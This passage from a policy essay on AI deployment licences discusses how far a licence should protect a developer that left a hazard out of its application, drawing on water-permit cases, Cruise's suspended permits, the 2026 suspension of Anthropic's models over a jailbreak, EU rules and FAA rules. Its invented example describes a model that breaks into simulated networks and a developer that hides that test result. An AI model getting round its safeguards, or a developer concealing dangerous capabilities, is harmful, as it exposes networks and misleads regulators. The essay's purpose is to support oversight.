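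The two selenium cases differ in what the agency had asked for and what it already knew. Virginia's application process required A & G to declare whether selenium was present, and A & G did not. In Kentucky, the agency had itself considered the possibility of selenium and chosen light monitoring. An AI developer could use *ICG Hazard* to argue that a regulator's own knowledge makes up for an incomplete application, but *A & G Coal* suggests that this argument fails where the law required the developer to disclose the hazard.

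Suppose an AI statute copied the three questions, and the developer in the invented example had obeyed every term of its licence. If the application required all network-intrusion results, the developer would fail the disclosure requirement, as A & G did, even if nobody who worked on the application had heard of the March test. If it required only a summary, the outcome would depend on what the regulator had contemplated. A regulator that had read the safety case would have thought about network intrusion. But it would have read there that the model could not break into networks, and it is hard to see how it could then have contemplated licensing one that can.

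These precedents have limits. The Sixth Circuit found the statute ambiguous and considered the Environmental Protection Agency's interpretation, according to ELR's *Sierra Club v. ICG Hazard, LLC* (2015). Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), American courts no longer defer to an agency's reading just because a statute is ambiguous, so they might interpret similar words in a new AI law differently. The shield also protects a company only from enforcement under the Clean Water Act, so a downstream landowner may still have a claim under state law, such as nuisance.

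### When the hazard is a capability

Water regulators work from a list of about 135 substances, according to the National Law Review, and a laboratory can measure how much selenium a sample contains. No comparable list of AI capabilities exists, and regulators cannot simply class a capability as present or absent when a model succeeded in 4 of 20 runs with one set of tools and in 0 of 10 runs in another test.

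Deciding whether the regulator contemplated a hazard, like deciding whether a developer knew of it, depends on how specific the awareness must be. If it were enough for the regulator to know in general that models can help with hacking, a single sentence in the licence acknowledging "possible cyber capabilities" would protect the developer, much as the acknowledgement of selenium helped ICG Hazard. The disclosed-hazard rule would then become a whole-product rule in practice.

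A deployment licence could likewise cover the capability the regulator was told about, at roughly the success rate and under roughly the conditions the application described. If the developer had reported the March result with the engineer's tools and prompts, and the regulator had licensed the model anyway, the licence would cover an intrusion carried out with similar tools, but not intrusions by a later version that succeeded in 19 runs out of 20. People would still dispute what counts as "similar", far more often than they dispute whether water contains selenium.

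Mines also discharge their own selenium at a known place, whereas a model usually causes harm through the requests of a user the developer has never met. No developer could list its future users, so licences should be tied to capabilities. The rule is also harsh on a developer whose model has a dangerous ability that nobody could have found by June, because the licence would not cover an ability the regulator did not contemplate. Legislators who thought this unfair could add an exception for hazards that no reasonable inquiry would have revealed.

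### The permission-only rule

A regulator deciding in June has to rely on incomplete evidence, much of it from the applicant, and the people whom the model later harms have no say in the decision. A court that later hears their claims can consider all the evidence, including the March result. It therefore makes sense for the regulator to decide whether deployment may begin, but not who pays for harm. American courts generally treat compliance with safety regulations this way, as evidence of reasonable care but not conclusive proof, and many drug-approval cases do the same.

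California adopted this rule in SB 813. Governor Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sen. McNerney's office. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to set up, by 2028, a system for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. Developers don't have to hire one, and the text does not grant immunity or provide for certifying developers or their models. If a developer is sued over harm, an audit's use of a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

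The law also has no provision on facts that a developer withholds from its auditor. The gap matters less than it did in the 2025 version, because there is no immunity to lose. A developer that hid the March result could still show a jury its audit, and the other side could reply that the auditor never saw the most important test. The law requires the agency to plan for suspending or removing auditors and to consider "material misrepresentations" in their audit reports, but this covers the auditor's misrepresentations, not the developer's. An auditor whom the developer had deceived might lose its designation for careless work, while the law would impose no penalty on the developer.

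Article 82 of the EU AI Act applies a similar idea to regulators' powers. It covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act and still endanger health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests. The procedure runs as follows:

1. A national authority evaluates the system, consulting the relevant fundamental-rights body.
2. If it finds that the system complies but presents a risk, it must order the company responsible to remove the risk, and may set a deadline.
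3. The company must correct every affected system it has supplied in the EU.
4. The authority informs the European Commission and the other member states, and the Commission decides whether the measure was justified.

Suppose a provider built the invented model into a system that runs safety equipment on a power grid, and left the March result out of its risk analysis. The system would probably not comply with the Act, and the authority could use its ordinary powers against non-compliant systems. Article 82 matters most when the paperwork was faultless, for example when a new attack appeared after release. The authority then has to prove only that there is a risk, regardless of what anyone knew.

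Product liability law, not Article 82, governs compensation. The EU's new product liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, compliance with safety requirements is one factor in deciding whether a product was defective. Compliance is a complete defence only if obeying the law caused the defect.

Under the permission-only rule, a developer that disclosed everything and followed every instruction can still lose in court. Its disclosures should help its defence, since a court will give more weight to a licence granted by a regulator that had seen all the evidence, but they protect it less than immunity would.

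Applied to the invented example, the three rules work out like this:

| | Whole-product | Disclosed-hazard | Permission-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the licence cover network intrusion on 1 September? | Yes | No | Yes, as permission to deploy |
| Could the victim claim compensation? | No, unless an exception applied | Yes | Yes |
| Would disclosing the March result have protected the developer? | It could only have put the licence at risk | Yes, if the regulator had still granted the licence | Only as evidence of care |

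A legislature could combine the last two rules, applying the disclosed-hazard rule to decide whether the regulator can penalise a developer for deploying a model with an unreported capability, and the permission-only rule to victims' claims. The Clean Water Act already works roughly like this. For AI, this is still a proposal, and it would need a workable way to describe capabilities in the application.

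### Void, revoked, suspended or amended

Losing protection for one hazard does not cancel the licence. In *A & G Coal*, the court denied the company the permit shield for its selenium discharges but did not declare its permit void. Federal water permit rules separately allow authorities to terminate a permit if the applicant failed to disclose all relevant facts, or to modify it if new information would have justified different conditions.

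If a licence is *void from the start*, the law treats it as never having existed. *Revocation* ends a licence that was valid until then. *Suspension* stops deployment for a time, usually while the authority investigates. *Amendment* lets deployment continue on new conditions.

If the statute follows a whole-product rule, whether the licence is revoked or void from the start matters a great deal in the invented example. Suppose the regulator discovers the March result on 15 September. If it revokes the licence that day, the developer keeps its protection for the intrusion on 1 September, because the licence was still in force then. If the licence was void from the start, the developer had no protection and may also have committed an offence by deploying a model without permission for three months. Under a permission-only rule, the victim's claim would be largely the same either way.

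Judges have long been hostile to decisions obtained by deception. In the 1956 English case *Lazarus Estates v Beasley*, Lord Denning said that "fraud unravels everything". American law applies this idea when a court revokes citizenship obtained by concealing a material fact. The revocation takes effect from the day the person became a citizen.

If leaving a hazard out of the application automatically made a licence void, nobody could tell whether a model was licensed until somebody found the omission, and rivals or customers might claim that a licence was void to escape a contract. It would be better to make the licence what lawyers call *voidable*, meaning that it is valid until the authority or a court sets it aside. The authority or court should be able to backdate that decision in cases of deliberate concealment.

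### Graded remedies in Britain's Insurance Act 2015

Until the Insurance Act took effect in 2016, a British insurer could treat a business policy as if it had never existed if the business had left out a material fact, even by honest mistake. The Act replaced this single remedy with a scale of remedies, which depend on whether the omission was deliberate or reckless and on what the insurer would have done if it had known. The last column of the table gives a suggested equivalent for AI licences, which is not part of any law.

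| Non-disclosure | Insurer's remedy | Equivalent for an AI licence |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate or reckless | Treat the policy as never made, refuse all claims and keep the premiums | Set the licence aside from the start and seek penalties |
| Neither, and the insurer would have refused | Treat the policy as never made, refuse all claims and return the premiums | Revoke from the date of the decision |
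| Neither, and the insurer would have set other terms | Treat the policy as including those terms | Add the missing conditions from now on |
| Neither, and the insurer would have charged more | Pay claims in proportion to the premium | None |

If an insurer charged £60,000 but would have charged £100,000 had it known about an undisclosed hazard, it pays 60% of each claim. A safety regulator cannot use that calculation, because it cannot partly permit an intrusion.

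The rest of the scale fits deployment licences better. If the regulator in the invented example would have refused the licence because of the March result, it should now revoke the licence. If it would have licensed the model only without the software tools that made the intrusions possible, it should add that condition. A developer that deliberately left out the result should not be eligible for this milder treatment, because otherwise it would lose nothing by trying to hide the result.

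The Act treats corrected terms as if they had applied from the start, and an AI statute should be more cautious about doing so. In insurance, this changes how much one business owes another, but in licensing it could make the developer guilty of breaching a condition that nobody had yet imposed. Regulators might also claim after a disaster that they would certainly have refused the licence, even if they would have granted it in June. Their decisions on similar applications, if there are any, would be more reliable evidence.

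### Cruise's driverless permits

The best-known suspension of an AI deployment permit concerned what a company told officials after receiving the permit. On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

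Cruise met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. The Department said that Cruise showed its officials video only up to the first stop and did not mention that the car had moved again. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. On 24 October, the Department suspended the company's permits for deployment and for testing without a driver, on the grounds that the vehicles were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver. In a 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted filing a false report about the crash with the national road-safety agency.

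The suspension shows that a licensing authority can act within weeks and let lower-risk activity continue. It does not show that a permit fails to cover a hazard left out of the application, because the crash happened long after Cruise applied. The Department also relied on the danger of the vehicles themselves, so we cannot tell from this case whether it would have suspended the permits for a misleading account of a harmless event.

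The Department's misrepresentation ground appears to cover statements made before a permit is issued as well as after. If a manufacturer's application had hidden a test in which its cars dragged a dummy, the Department could probably have used the same ground once it found out. This is an inference from the wording of the rules, and Cruise's case did not test it.

### Washington's suspension of Anthropic's models

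The US government's action against Anthropic in June 2026 is a weaker precedent, because Anthropic had no licence that could be revoked. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that ten days earlier, the White House had chosen voluntary review of new models and disclaimed mandatory licensing. The Commerce Department created a new licence requirement rather than withdrawing permission.

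The models were Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra guardrails for public use. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter on 12 June. Commerce can use such a letter to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. As its legal basis, the letter cited an export regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, and a provision that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

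The letter covered every foreign national, including those in the United States. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality. Commerce had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security, 2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

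Harvard Law Review doubts that the export rules reach this far. The rules treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, but someone who prompts a model receives only an answer, not the model's weights or source code. Commerce might reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough answers. But the rules don't treat the release of compiled software to such a person as an export, even when a skilled programmer could partly reconstruct its source code. A company sued over the order on 23 June.

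On the public evidence, non-disclosure was not part of the legal basis. The government's concern was a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's guardrails. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had demonstrated the jailbreak and Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon. Sacks was accusing Anthropic of failing to act on a hazard, not of hiding one.

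Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* relays a Politico report that officials doubted the safeguards were as strong as Anthropic had claimed. This is the closest thing to a complaint about candour. To show non-disclosure, the officials would have needed evidence that Anthropic knew before the launch about this jailbreak, or about results that contradicted its claims.

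By contrast, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had warned at launch that narrow jailbreaks were possible and that broad ones would probably be found eventually. It also said that the US government had helped test the safeguards beforehand, and that the jailbreak had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. These are the company's own claims. A general warning would not disclose a specific jailbreak that a developer already knew about, but nobody has publicly shown that Anthropic knew of one.

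Officials in the United States and Britain had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to the think tank CEPA, but this did not protect Anthropic. The result resembles a permission-only rule, but no statute sets the grounds for intervention. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* (Gold, 2026) reports that Commerce first let selected organisations use Mythos again, then lifted the controls altogether on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*, in the Hindustan Times, quotes the Commerce Secretary as saying that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, address them, and tell the government about malicious activity. The settlement therefore included disclosure, although the government had not accused Anthropic of failing to disclose.

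Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government lacks proportionate remedies for cases like this. Anthropic's draft bill would address a different weakness, the lack of an independent decision-maker, by having a judge decide at Commerce's request. Reuters reports that no other federal department or officer could suspend a model under the bill. A judge would at least have asked for the evidence before 12 June ended, but the draft as reported would still offer few options between leaving a model on the market and stopping it.

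### Customers who relied on the licence

A suspension also hurts businesses that have done nothing wrong. When Fable 5 went offline, companies that had built it into their products faced interruptions even if all their staff were American. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised them to check their systems for links to the two models, including software that switched automatically to the newest version. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so some customers had an alternative.

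Suppose that, in the invented example, a software company started using the licensed model in July to check its clients' networks for weaknesses. It had read the licence but had no access to the developer's files. If the licence was void from the start, the company may have spent the summer using an unlicensed model. Punishing the company for that would be unfair, so a licensing statute should expressly provide that setting a licence aside does not make a customer's earlier use unlawful if the customer acted in good faith.

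Sales law in Britain and the United States draws a similar line. Someone who buys goods in good faith from a seller who obtained them by fraud can usually keep them if the original owner had not yet cancelled the sale to the fraudster. The analogy supports protecting what the customer did before it learned of the omission, but not letting the customer carry on afterwards. Keeping a painting that a seller obtained by fraud endangers nobody, whereas a model that can break into networks remains dangerous however innocently the customer acquired it.

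The regulator can reduce the damage by amending the licence instead of suspending it, if the hazard allows. Customers who use the model to summarise documents could keep using it while the developer disables the software tools behind the March result. The company that checks networks would probably lose the function it was paying for. It should claim those losses from the developer that left out the result, and the claim will be much easier to bring if the developer promised in the contract that its licence application was complete.

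If the regulator publishes the March result on 15 September and the company leaves the tools connected, the company can no longer rely in good faith on its July reading of the licence.

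## How known hazards should be disclosed when an authorisation is issued

If a licence protects a developer only for the hazards it disclosed, the law has to define what counts as disclosure. In the invented example, the developer could have written in its application that the model "may have some cyber capabilities". That would have been true but would not have helped the regulator decide whether to grant the licence, refuse it or add conditions.

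### What a disclosure should contain

A useful disclosure gives the regulator enough detail to disagree with the developer. No AI law requires all of the following in one place, so this is a proposal:

- the hazard itself
- the conditions of the test that revealed it
- the results before and after the developer added safeguards
- any evidence that points the other way
- how confident the developer is, and why
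- the controls in place
- the risk that remains
- the name of the person who accepts that risk

The entry below shows how the developer's hazard log might have recorded the March result on 1 May. It assumes that the engineer told the head of safety, who ordered a second test in April. That test and the other new details are invented too.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and dates | H-017, opened 4 March, revised 1 May |
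| Hazard | The model can break into a poorly defended computer network with little human help |
| Source | An engineer's test on 3 March, with transcripts in the shared results folder |
| Test conditions | Version without safeguards, given a network scanner and the ability to run code; simulated network of 12 machines, three with published flaws; success means control of the main server |
| Result before safeguards | 4 successes in 20 runs (20%; 95% interval 6% to 44%) |
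| Result after safeguards | 1 success in 40 runs on 14 April, with the release version and the same tools and network (2.5%; 95% interval 0.1% to 13%) |
| Contrary evidence | 0 successes in 10 runs in the May test, but that evaluator had no scanner |
| Confidence | High that the ability is real, because a second engineer checked all four March successes; low that 2.5% is accurate, because nobody tried hard to get round the model's refusals |
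| Controls | Training to refuse attacks; scanner off by default; monitoring that closes an account after five suspected attempts |
| Remaining risk | About a 12% chance of success for an attacker who makes five attempts on a similar network; higher for anyone who opens several accounts |
| Effect on the safety case | Remove the claim that the model cannot complete a network intrusion; the case now depends on the controls |
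| Next review | 1 August, or earlier if the model gains new tools or someone publishes a way round its refusals |
| Signatory | The head of safety, by name |

The 12% comes from treating the five attempts as independent, each with a 2.5% chance of success: 1 − 0.975^5 ≈ 0.12. If the true rate is 13%, the top of the interval, the chance rises to about 50%. If the monitoring fails and the attacker can make 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 92% at a rate of 2.5%. The regulator should therefore ask how the developer tested the monitoring, which it would not have known to do if told only that 0 of 10 runs succeeded.

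A regulator might well refuse a licence on these figures. But it might also grant one on condition that the scanner stays off.

Developers may fill in the confidence and remaining-risk fields with vague prose. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten research papers and found that nine discussed their limitations in substance. In a separate audit of eight papers, scores for structured lists of uncertainties and numerical statements of remaining risk were near zero. Both samples are tiny and consist of research papers, not licence applications, but they suggest that a form should have a separate field for each item, since authors who admit to limitations may still not quantify them.

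The person who signs should have the power to delay the release. A junior employee's signature shows who filled in the form but not who decided that the risk was acceptable.

### Results before and after safeguards

When a model with safeguards fails every run of a test, it may lack the ability or may only be refusing to use it. The difference matters once a user finds a way round the refusals.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that developers should report the results of tests run both before and after safeguards are added. Tests before safeguards show how much harm is possible if someone tricks the model, retrains it or steals its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Tests after safeguards show whether the safeguards work, including against people trying to defeat them. A model with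 little dangerous ability may seem safe even though its safeguards are poor, and the developer may then rely on the same safeguards for a more capable successor.

The case study covers four models, all now superseded. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured each model's ability with chemistry questions that were relevant to weapons but mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests an attacker might make and counted how often each model complied.

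| Model | Correct answers | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Judged only by their scores for correct answers, GPT-4o and o1 would have seemed equally risky. A reader who saw only the compliance rates would have grouped o1 with the two less knowledgeable models, and might have overlooked how much more harm it could do if its weights leaked. Both columns together show that GPT-4o was the model that combined knowledge with compliance.

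The case study is better evidence for the reporting format than for any verdict on the models. Bowen and colleagues chose cut-offs of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, which they call arbitrary. A knowledge cut-off of 50% would have put Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the high-knowledge group. A model that complies may give a wrong answer, and answering exam-style questions is very different from helping someone build a weapon.

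At a minimum, they want companies to disclose whether a model exceeds danger thresholds set in advance. They also want government AI institutes to be able to test versions of the model without safeguards. Disclosing only whether a model exceeds a threshold would be too little for a licence application. If the developer in the invented example had set its threshold at 50%, it could have truthfully reported the March result as "below threshold", and the regulator would not have learned that the model succeeded in one run out of five.

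### Reasons for leaving a hazard out

No application can cover every hazard, so developers should also list what they have excluded and explain why. Few of the twelve developers assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) did this well in their published frameworks. The assessment, by the nonprofit SaferAI, scored their policies for managing catastrophic risk against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A developer that matched the highest score on every criterion would have received 54%.

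Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, an Abu Dhabi company, scored above 10% for explaining their exclusions. The assessment discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Cohere did explain why it left out radiological and nuclear risks and the risk of models acting or copying themselves autonomously. It argued that research on how likely these risks are is still immature and often doesn't explain clearly how the harm would happen.

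Cohere at least tells readers what is missing in its explanation. But immature research is a reason to be unsure about a risk and does not show that the risk is small. It would be an even weaker excuse for omitting the March result, which came from the developer's own test.

OpenAI and Meta published criteria for choosing which risks to track, such as whether the harm would be severe and measurable. According to Stelling and colleagues, neither company explained why the risks it excluded failed those criteria, so outsiders could not check whether the companies had applied the criteria consistently.

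A justified exclusion applies a stated criterion to a particular hazard and gives evidence that others can check. For example, a developer might exclude help with radiological weapons because outside physicists found that its model added nothing to what they could learn from a web search. The developer would also promise to repeat the test for the next version. A statement such as "We focus on the most significant risks" doesn't justify an exclusion, because a developer could say it about any list of hazards.

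The scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than it promised in its framework. Some of the frameworks have also changed, including Anthropic's, which the company replaced in February 2026. All twelve developers scored 10% or less on having a process to discover new kinds of risk, which is a more serious limitation for omitted hazards because a list of exclusions covers only the hazards that somebody thought of excluding.

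### The EU's Model Report

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the most detailed disclosure rules now in use for frontier models. Developers that sign it must write a Safety and Security Model Report before putting a model with systemic risk on the market. Those that don't sign can show by other means that they comply with the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

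The developer's reasons for accepting the risks must include details of its safety margins. The report must also contain:

- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with the method, the scoring and how the testers drew out the model's abilities
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model "fully elicited", meaning that testers have tried to bring out everything it can do
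- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, plus any others that materially affect the understanding of a risk
- the uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model
- the safeguards and their limitations
- available reports from independent evaluators, or a justification for not using any

The March result would clearly belong in such a report as a relevant evaluation result. The comparison of risks is close to what FAR.AI proposes. The random samples would also make it harder to describe the March test misleadingly. If the developer had to supply five of the 20 transcripts, chosen at random, there would be about a 72% chance that at least one showed a successful intrusion. But random samples would not help if the developer left out the whole test.

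The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it supplies an interim version without delay. The interim version must include the justification for release and any major changes in the risk landscape, but it can omit the test results. The public could therefore be using the model for about three weeks before the Office sees its test results.

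The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. The European Commission gives these examples:

- a condition that the developer said would defeat its justification has occurred
- the model's abilities or tools have changed or will change materially
- people use the model, or build it into other systems, in materially different ways
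- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one
- new developments suggest that the risk assessment was materially inaccurate

If a developer plans to change a model, it must finish updating its report on that model before releasing the change. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed. Every update must include a log of what changed and why, so readers can see when a claim has been removed.

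Smaller companies may give less detail. That is reasonable for descriptions of internal procedures but not for an entry like the one for March, because an intrusion does the same damage whatever the size of the company that built the model.

### The American duty for aircraft

American aircraft manufacturers have had to report failures and defects promptly for about half a century, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's proposed rule *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024). In 2020 Congress added a duty to disclose specified safety information about large aeroplanes, before and after the agency approves the design. It acted after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The aircraft's MCAS software could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and false data from a single sensor could trigger it repeatedly.

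According to the FAA, investigators found that Boeing had not adequately told the agency about changes to the MCAS software during certification. Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser from 0.55 to 2.5 degrees and had extended its use to lower speeds and altitudes. Boeing's safety assessments considered a single activation but not repeated ones. An AI developer would make a similar mistake if it reported the success rate for one attempted intrusion but ignored what an attacker could achieve in a hundred attempts.

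The statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, applies to companies that hold or seek a type certificate, the FAA's approval of a design, for a large passenger or cargo aeroplane. They must submit five kinds of "safety critical information":

- how any system works and fails if it can control the aeroplane without a command from the crew
- how the autopilot and automatic throttle work, fail and show the crew what they are doing
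- any failure or operating condition that the company expects to have hazardous or catastrophic results
- any handling defect that would break the rules if software did not correct it
- safety assessments of these systems and of any others whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic

The item on handling defects is the closest precedent for reporting results obtained before safeguards are applied. Besides showing that the aeroplane handles well with the software running, a manufacturer must disclose the defect that the software corrects, so that officials can consider what happens if the correction fails.

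Manufacturers must also report newly discovered information that would materially change what they have already submitted. A company that knowingly breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and the FAA must consider how long the company knew the information without disclosing it. The FAA must also revoke the airline pilot's licence of anyone who knowingly makes a false statement on these matters for the company. This affects only staff who hold such a licence, but it is an example of how a statute can hold individuals accountable.

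Congress also told the FAA to change its procedures for amended certificates, the kind Boeing had obtained for the 737 MAX. According to a note in the U.S. Code, applicants should list all the new systems and intended changes they know of in a single document at the start. An AI regulator could ask for the same when a developer seeks approval for a new version of a licensed model, since an update that looks small may add a tool that makes an old hazard serious.

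The FAA wanted manufacturers, under its 2024 proposal, to send the information directly to the agency, even where it had authorised company staff to make certification decisions on its behalf. For existing certificates, it would have treated information as "known" if, for example, a current manager or an employee involved in certification knew it. The engineer in the invented example might fall outside that definition. An AI rule modelled on it should also count what is known by anyone who tests for dangerous abilities.

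The FAA also has long-standing definitions of "hazardous" and "catastrophic" failures, which AI lacks, and requires that catastrophic ones be extremely improbable, at less than one per billion flight hours. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI-assisted intrusion nearly that precisely. An AI statute would need to list the abilities developers must report, such as breaking into networks, and could not rely on developers to judge which results are "catastrophic".

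### Hazards found after the application

Suppose nobody at the developer's head office knew about the March result until 20 May, when a manager opened the file. The safety case was already signed, and the licence was due on 1 June. If the developer only had to be truthful on the day it applied, it could have waited 12 days and received the licence without disclosing the result.

The FAA proposal deals with this by requiring applicants to report anything that would materially alter their earlier submission within three business days of discovering it. This includes information that could affect an assumption behind the aircraft's certification or a finding that it complies with the rules. An equivalent rule for AI would cover the March result, because it contradicts the claim that the model cannot complete an intrusion.

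The signatory should also have to confirm, on the day the regulator grants the licence, that the disclosure is still complete. Lenders often require similar confirmation before they release a loan. A hazard discovered the evening before would then delay the licence for as long as the regulator needed to consider it.

If the manager opened the file on 2 June, after the regulator had granted the licence, the timing might affect whether the application was misleading and what happens to the licence, but the regulator would need the information just as urgently. The proposed FAA deadline would therefore be the same for companies that already hold a certificate.

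The EU deadlines are looser for hazards than for harm. Under the Code, a developer should complete an update "within a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the grounds for it, and then has five business days to give the AI Office the confirmed version. For serious incidents the deadlines are fixed:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025)
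- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or violations of fundamental rights, also according to ALLAI

The developer could therefore take longer to report the March result than to report the intrusion it foreshadowed. The difference has some justification, because a test result may be a scoring error, and checking takes time. A two-stage deadline would allow time for checking. The developer could send a short notice with the raw transcripts within three business days and a complete log entry within 30 days. If the result proved to be an error, the developer could withdraw the notice and explain why.

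### What each reader should receive

The engineer's prompts would help the regulator repeat the March test, but they would also help a criminal. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose sending different information to different readers. Only governments would receive details of how a developer trains and deploys its models. Governments, other developers and independent experts would receive information on risks, dangerous abilities and safeguards, but a developer would have to contribute its own information to receive that of others.

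They admit that these categories overlap, since describing a safeguard may reveal how the model works. They also want government recipients to be able to keep secrets, understand the material, act on it and remain independent. Collecting the March transcripts could increase the risk if the agency cannot protect them.

Business customers need practical instructions more than test scores. The U.S. Code requires the FAA to ensure that flight manuals explain the systems that can act on their own and what the crew should do if those systems fail. Under the EU Code, according to Freshfields' *The final General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that build a model into their products can ask for further information they need about the model's capabilities and limitations, and should normally get it within 14 days. But customers can ask only about hazards they have reason to suspect, so an AI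 licence should require the developer to send warnings like the one about the scanner without being asked.

Adding members of the public gives four groups of readers. For the March result, the division might look like this:

| Reader | What they receive |
|---|---|
| Regulator | The complete log entry, with prompts, tools and every transcript |
| Other developers and vetted experts | The hazard, an outline of the test, and which safeguards worked |
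| Business customers | A warning to keep the scanner disconnected, and what to do if the model attempts an intrusion |
| The public | The two success rates, the controls, and a note of what the developer has withheld |

The public summary could be two sentences long: "The model broke into a simulated, poorly defended network in 4 of 20 attempts without safeguards and in 1 of 40 with them. We have withheld the prompts and tools from this summary and given them to the regulator."

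A developer that removes details should mark where it removed them and give the reason. SB 53 already requires developers to describe and justify redactions in their published documents, as far as the need for secrecy allows, and to keep the unredacted text for five years. The European Commission's Code gives the AI Office fuller access, entitling it to a Model Report with no redactions except those that national security law requires.

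Neither rule includes a way for outsiders to challenge a redaction. Navaie proposes a four-level scale of disclosure for safety research and a procedure for ruling on information that could itself be dangerous. A licensing statute could adopt something similar, with a reviewer outside the company who can see the full text and order publication. Redactions should also expire unless the developer renews them, because a method that is dangerous to publish now may be common knowledge six months later.

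### Long lists, lawsuits and secrecy

A duty to disclose more could make the most serious hazards harder to find. A developer that runs thousands of tests could send the regulator every result, and an official might never reach the one that reveals a serious hazard. The developer could do this to hide the hazard, or its lawyers might do it out of caution.

A short front section, with the full log attached, would help reduce the risk of overload. But if the developer ranked the entries, it could call the March result minor and put it at the back. Any result that contradicts a claim in the safety case should therefore go in the front section, however minor the developer thinks it is. Under that rule, the developer would have had to print the four successful intrusions beside its claim that the model could not carry out any. The aviation statute also keeps its list manageable by naming the kinds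 of information that matter. The risk of overload is a good reason to organise disclosures in these ways, but it does little to justify letting developers send less.

Developers may also fear, realistically, that what they disclose will be used against them in court. Under the FAA's *14 CFR Part 13*, reports that companies must submit to the agency can be used in investigations, penalty cases and other legal proceedings, unless the rule that requires a particular report limits its use. An injured person's lawyer could use a signed entry to show that the developer knew about the hazard and released the model anyway.

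But the March file existed before anyone disclosed it, and a claimant could often obtain it in a lawsuit. The developer would then have to explain the hazard and why it had not disclosed it. Disclosure may even help the developer by showing that it tested the model, warned the regulator and added controls. The objection is stronger for written judgements that exist only because the form requires them, such as the estimate of a 12% remaining risk. Staff who expect to see their estimates in court will probably make them vaguer.

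Legislators can reduce that fear without hiding the facts. The European Commission's Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a recital in a voluntary code may carry little weight in court. A statute could go further by barring claimants from using the developer's risk estimate as an admission of fault, while still letting them use the test results. Developers that disclose a hazard late or incompletely should not get this protection, because its purpose is to reward candour.

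Confidential disclosure also lets dishonest developers hide omissions. Readers of the published log cannot tell whether a blacked-out paragraph contains a dangerous prompt or an embarrassing result, and if the developer deletes the whole entry, readers do not know there is anything to ask about.

The developer should therefore be allowed to redact the details of an entry but not to hide that the entry exists. Readers would still see that H-017 concerns network intrusion, that it is open and who signed it. The regulator could compare the public version with the full one and penalise a developer that used security as an excuse to redact. Sometimes even revealing that an entry exists could help attackers, for example when the developer has found a simple way round its safeguards and has not yet fixed it. The regulator could then approve a short delay in publishing the entry, with a fixed end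 date, much as software companies often keep a security flaw secret until they have a fix.

These checks depend on officials with the time and skill to read what they receive. They also cannot reveal a result that the developer withheld from both the regulator and the public. To find such a result, the regulator needs the power to inspect the developer's test records, and the developer's staff need a safe way to report a missing entry.

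## Who must prove that a hazard was known

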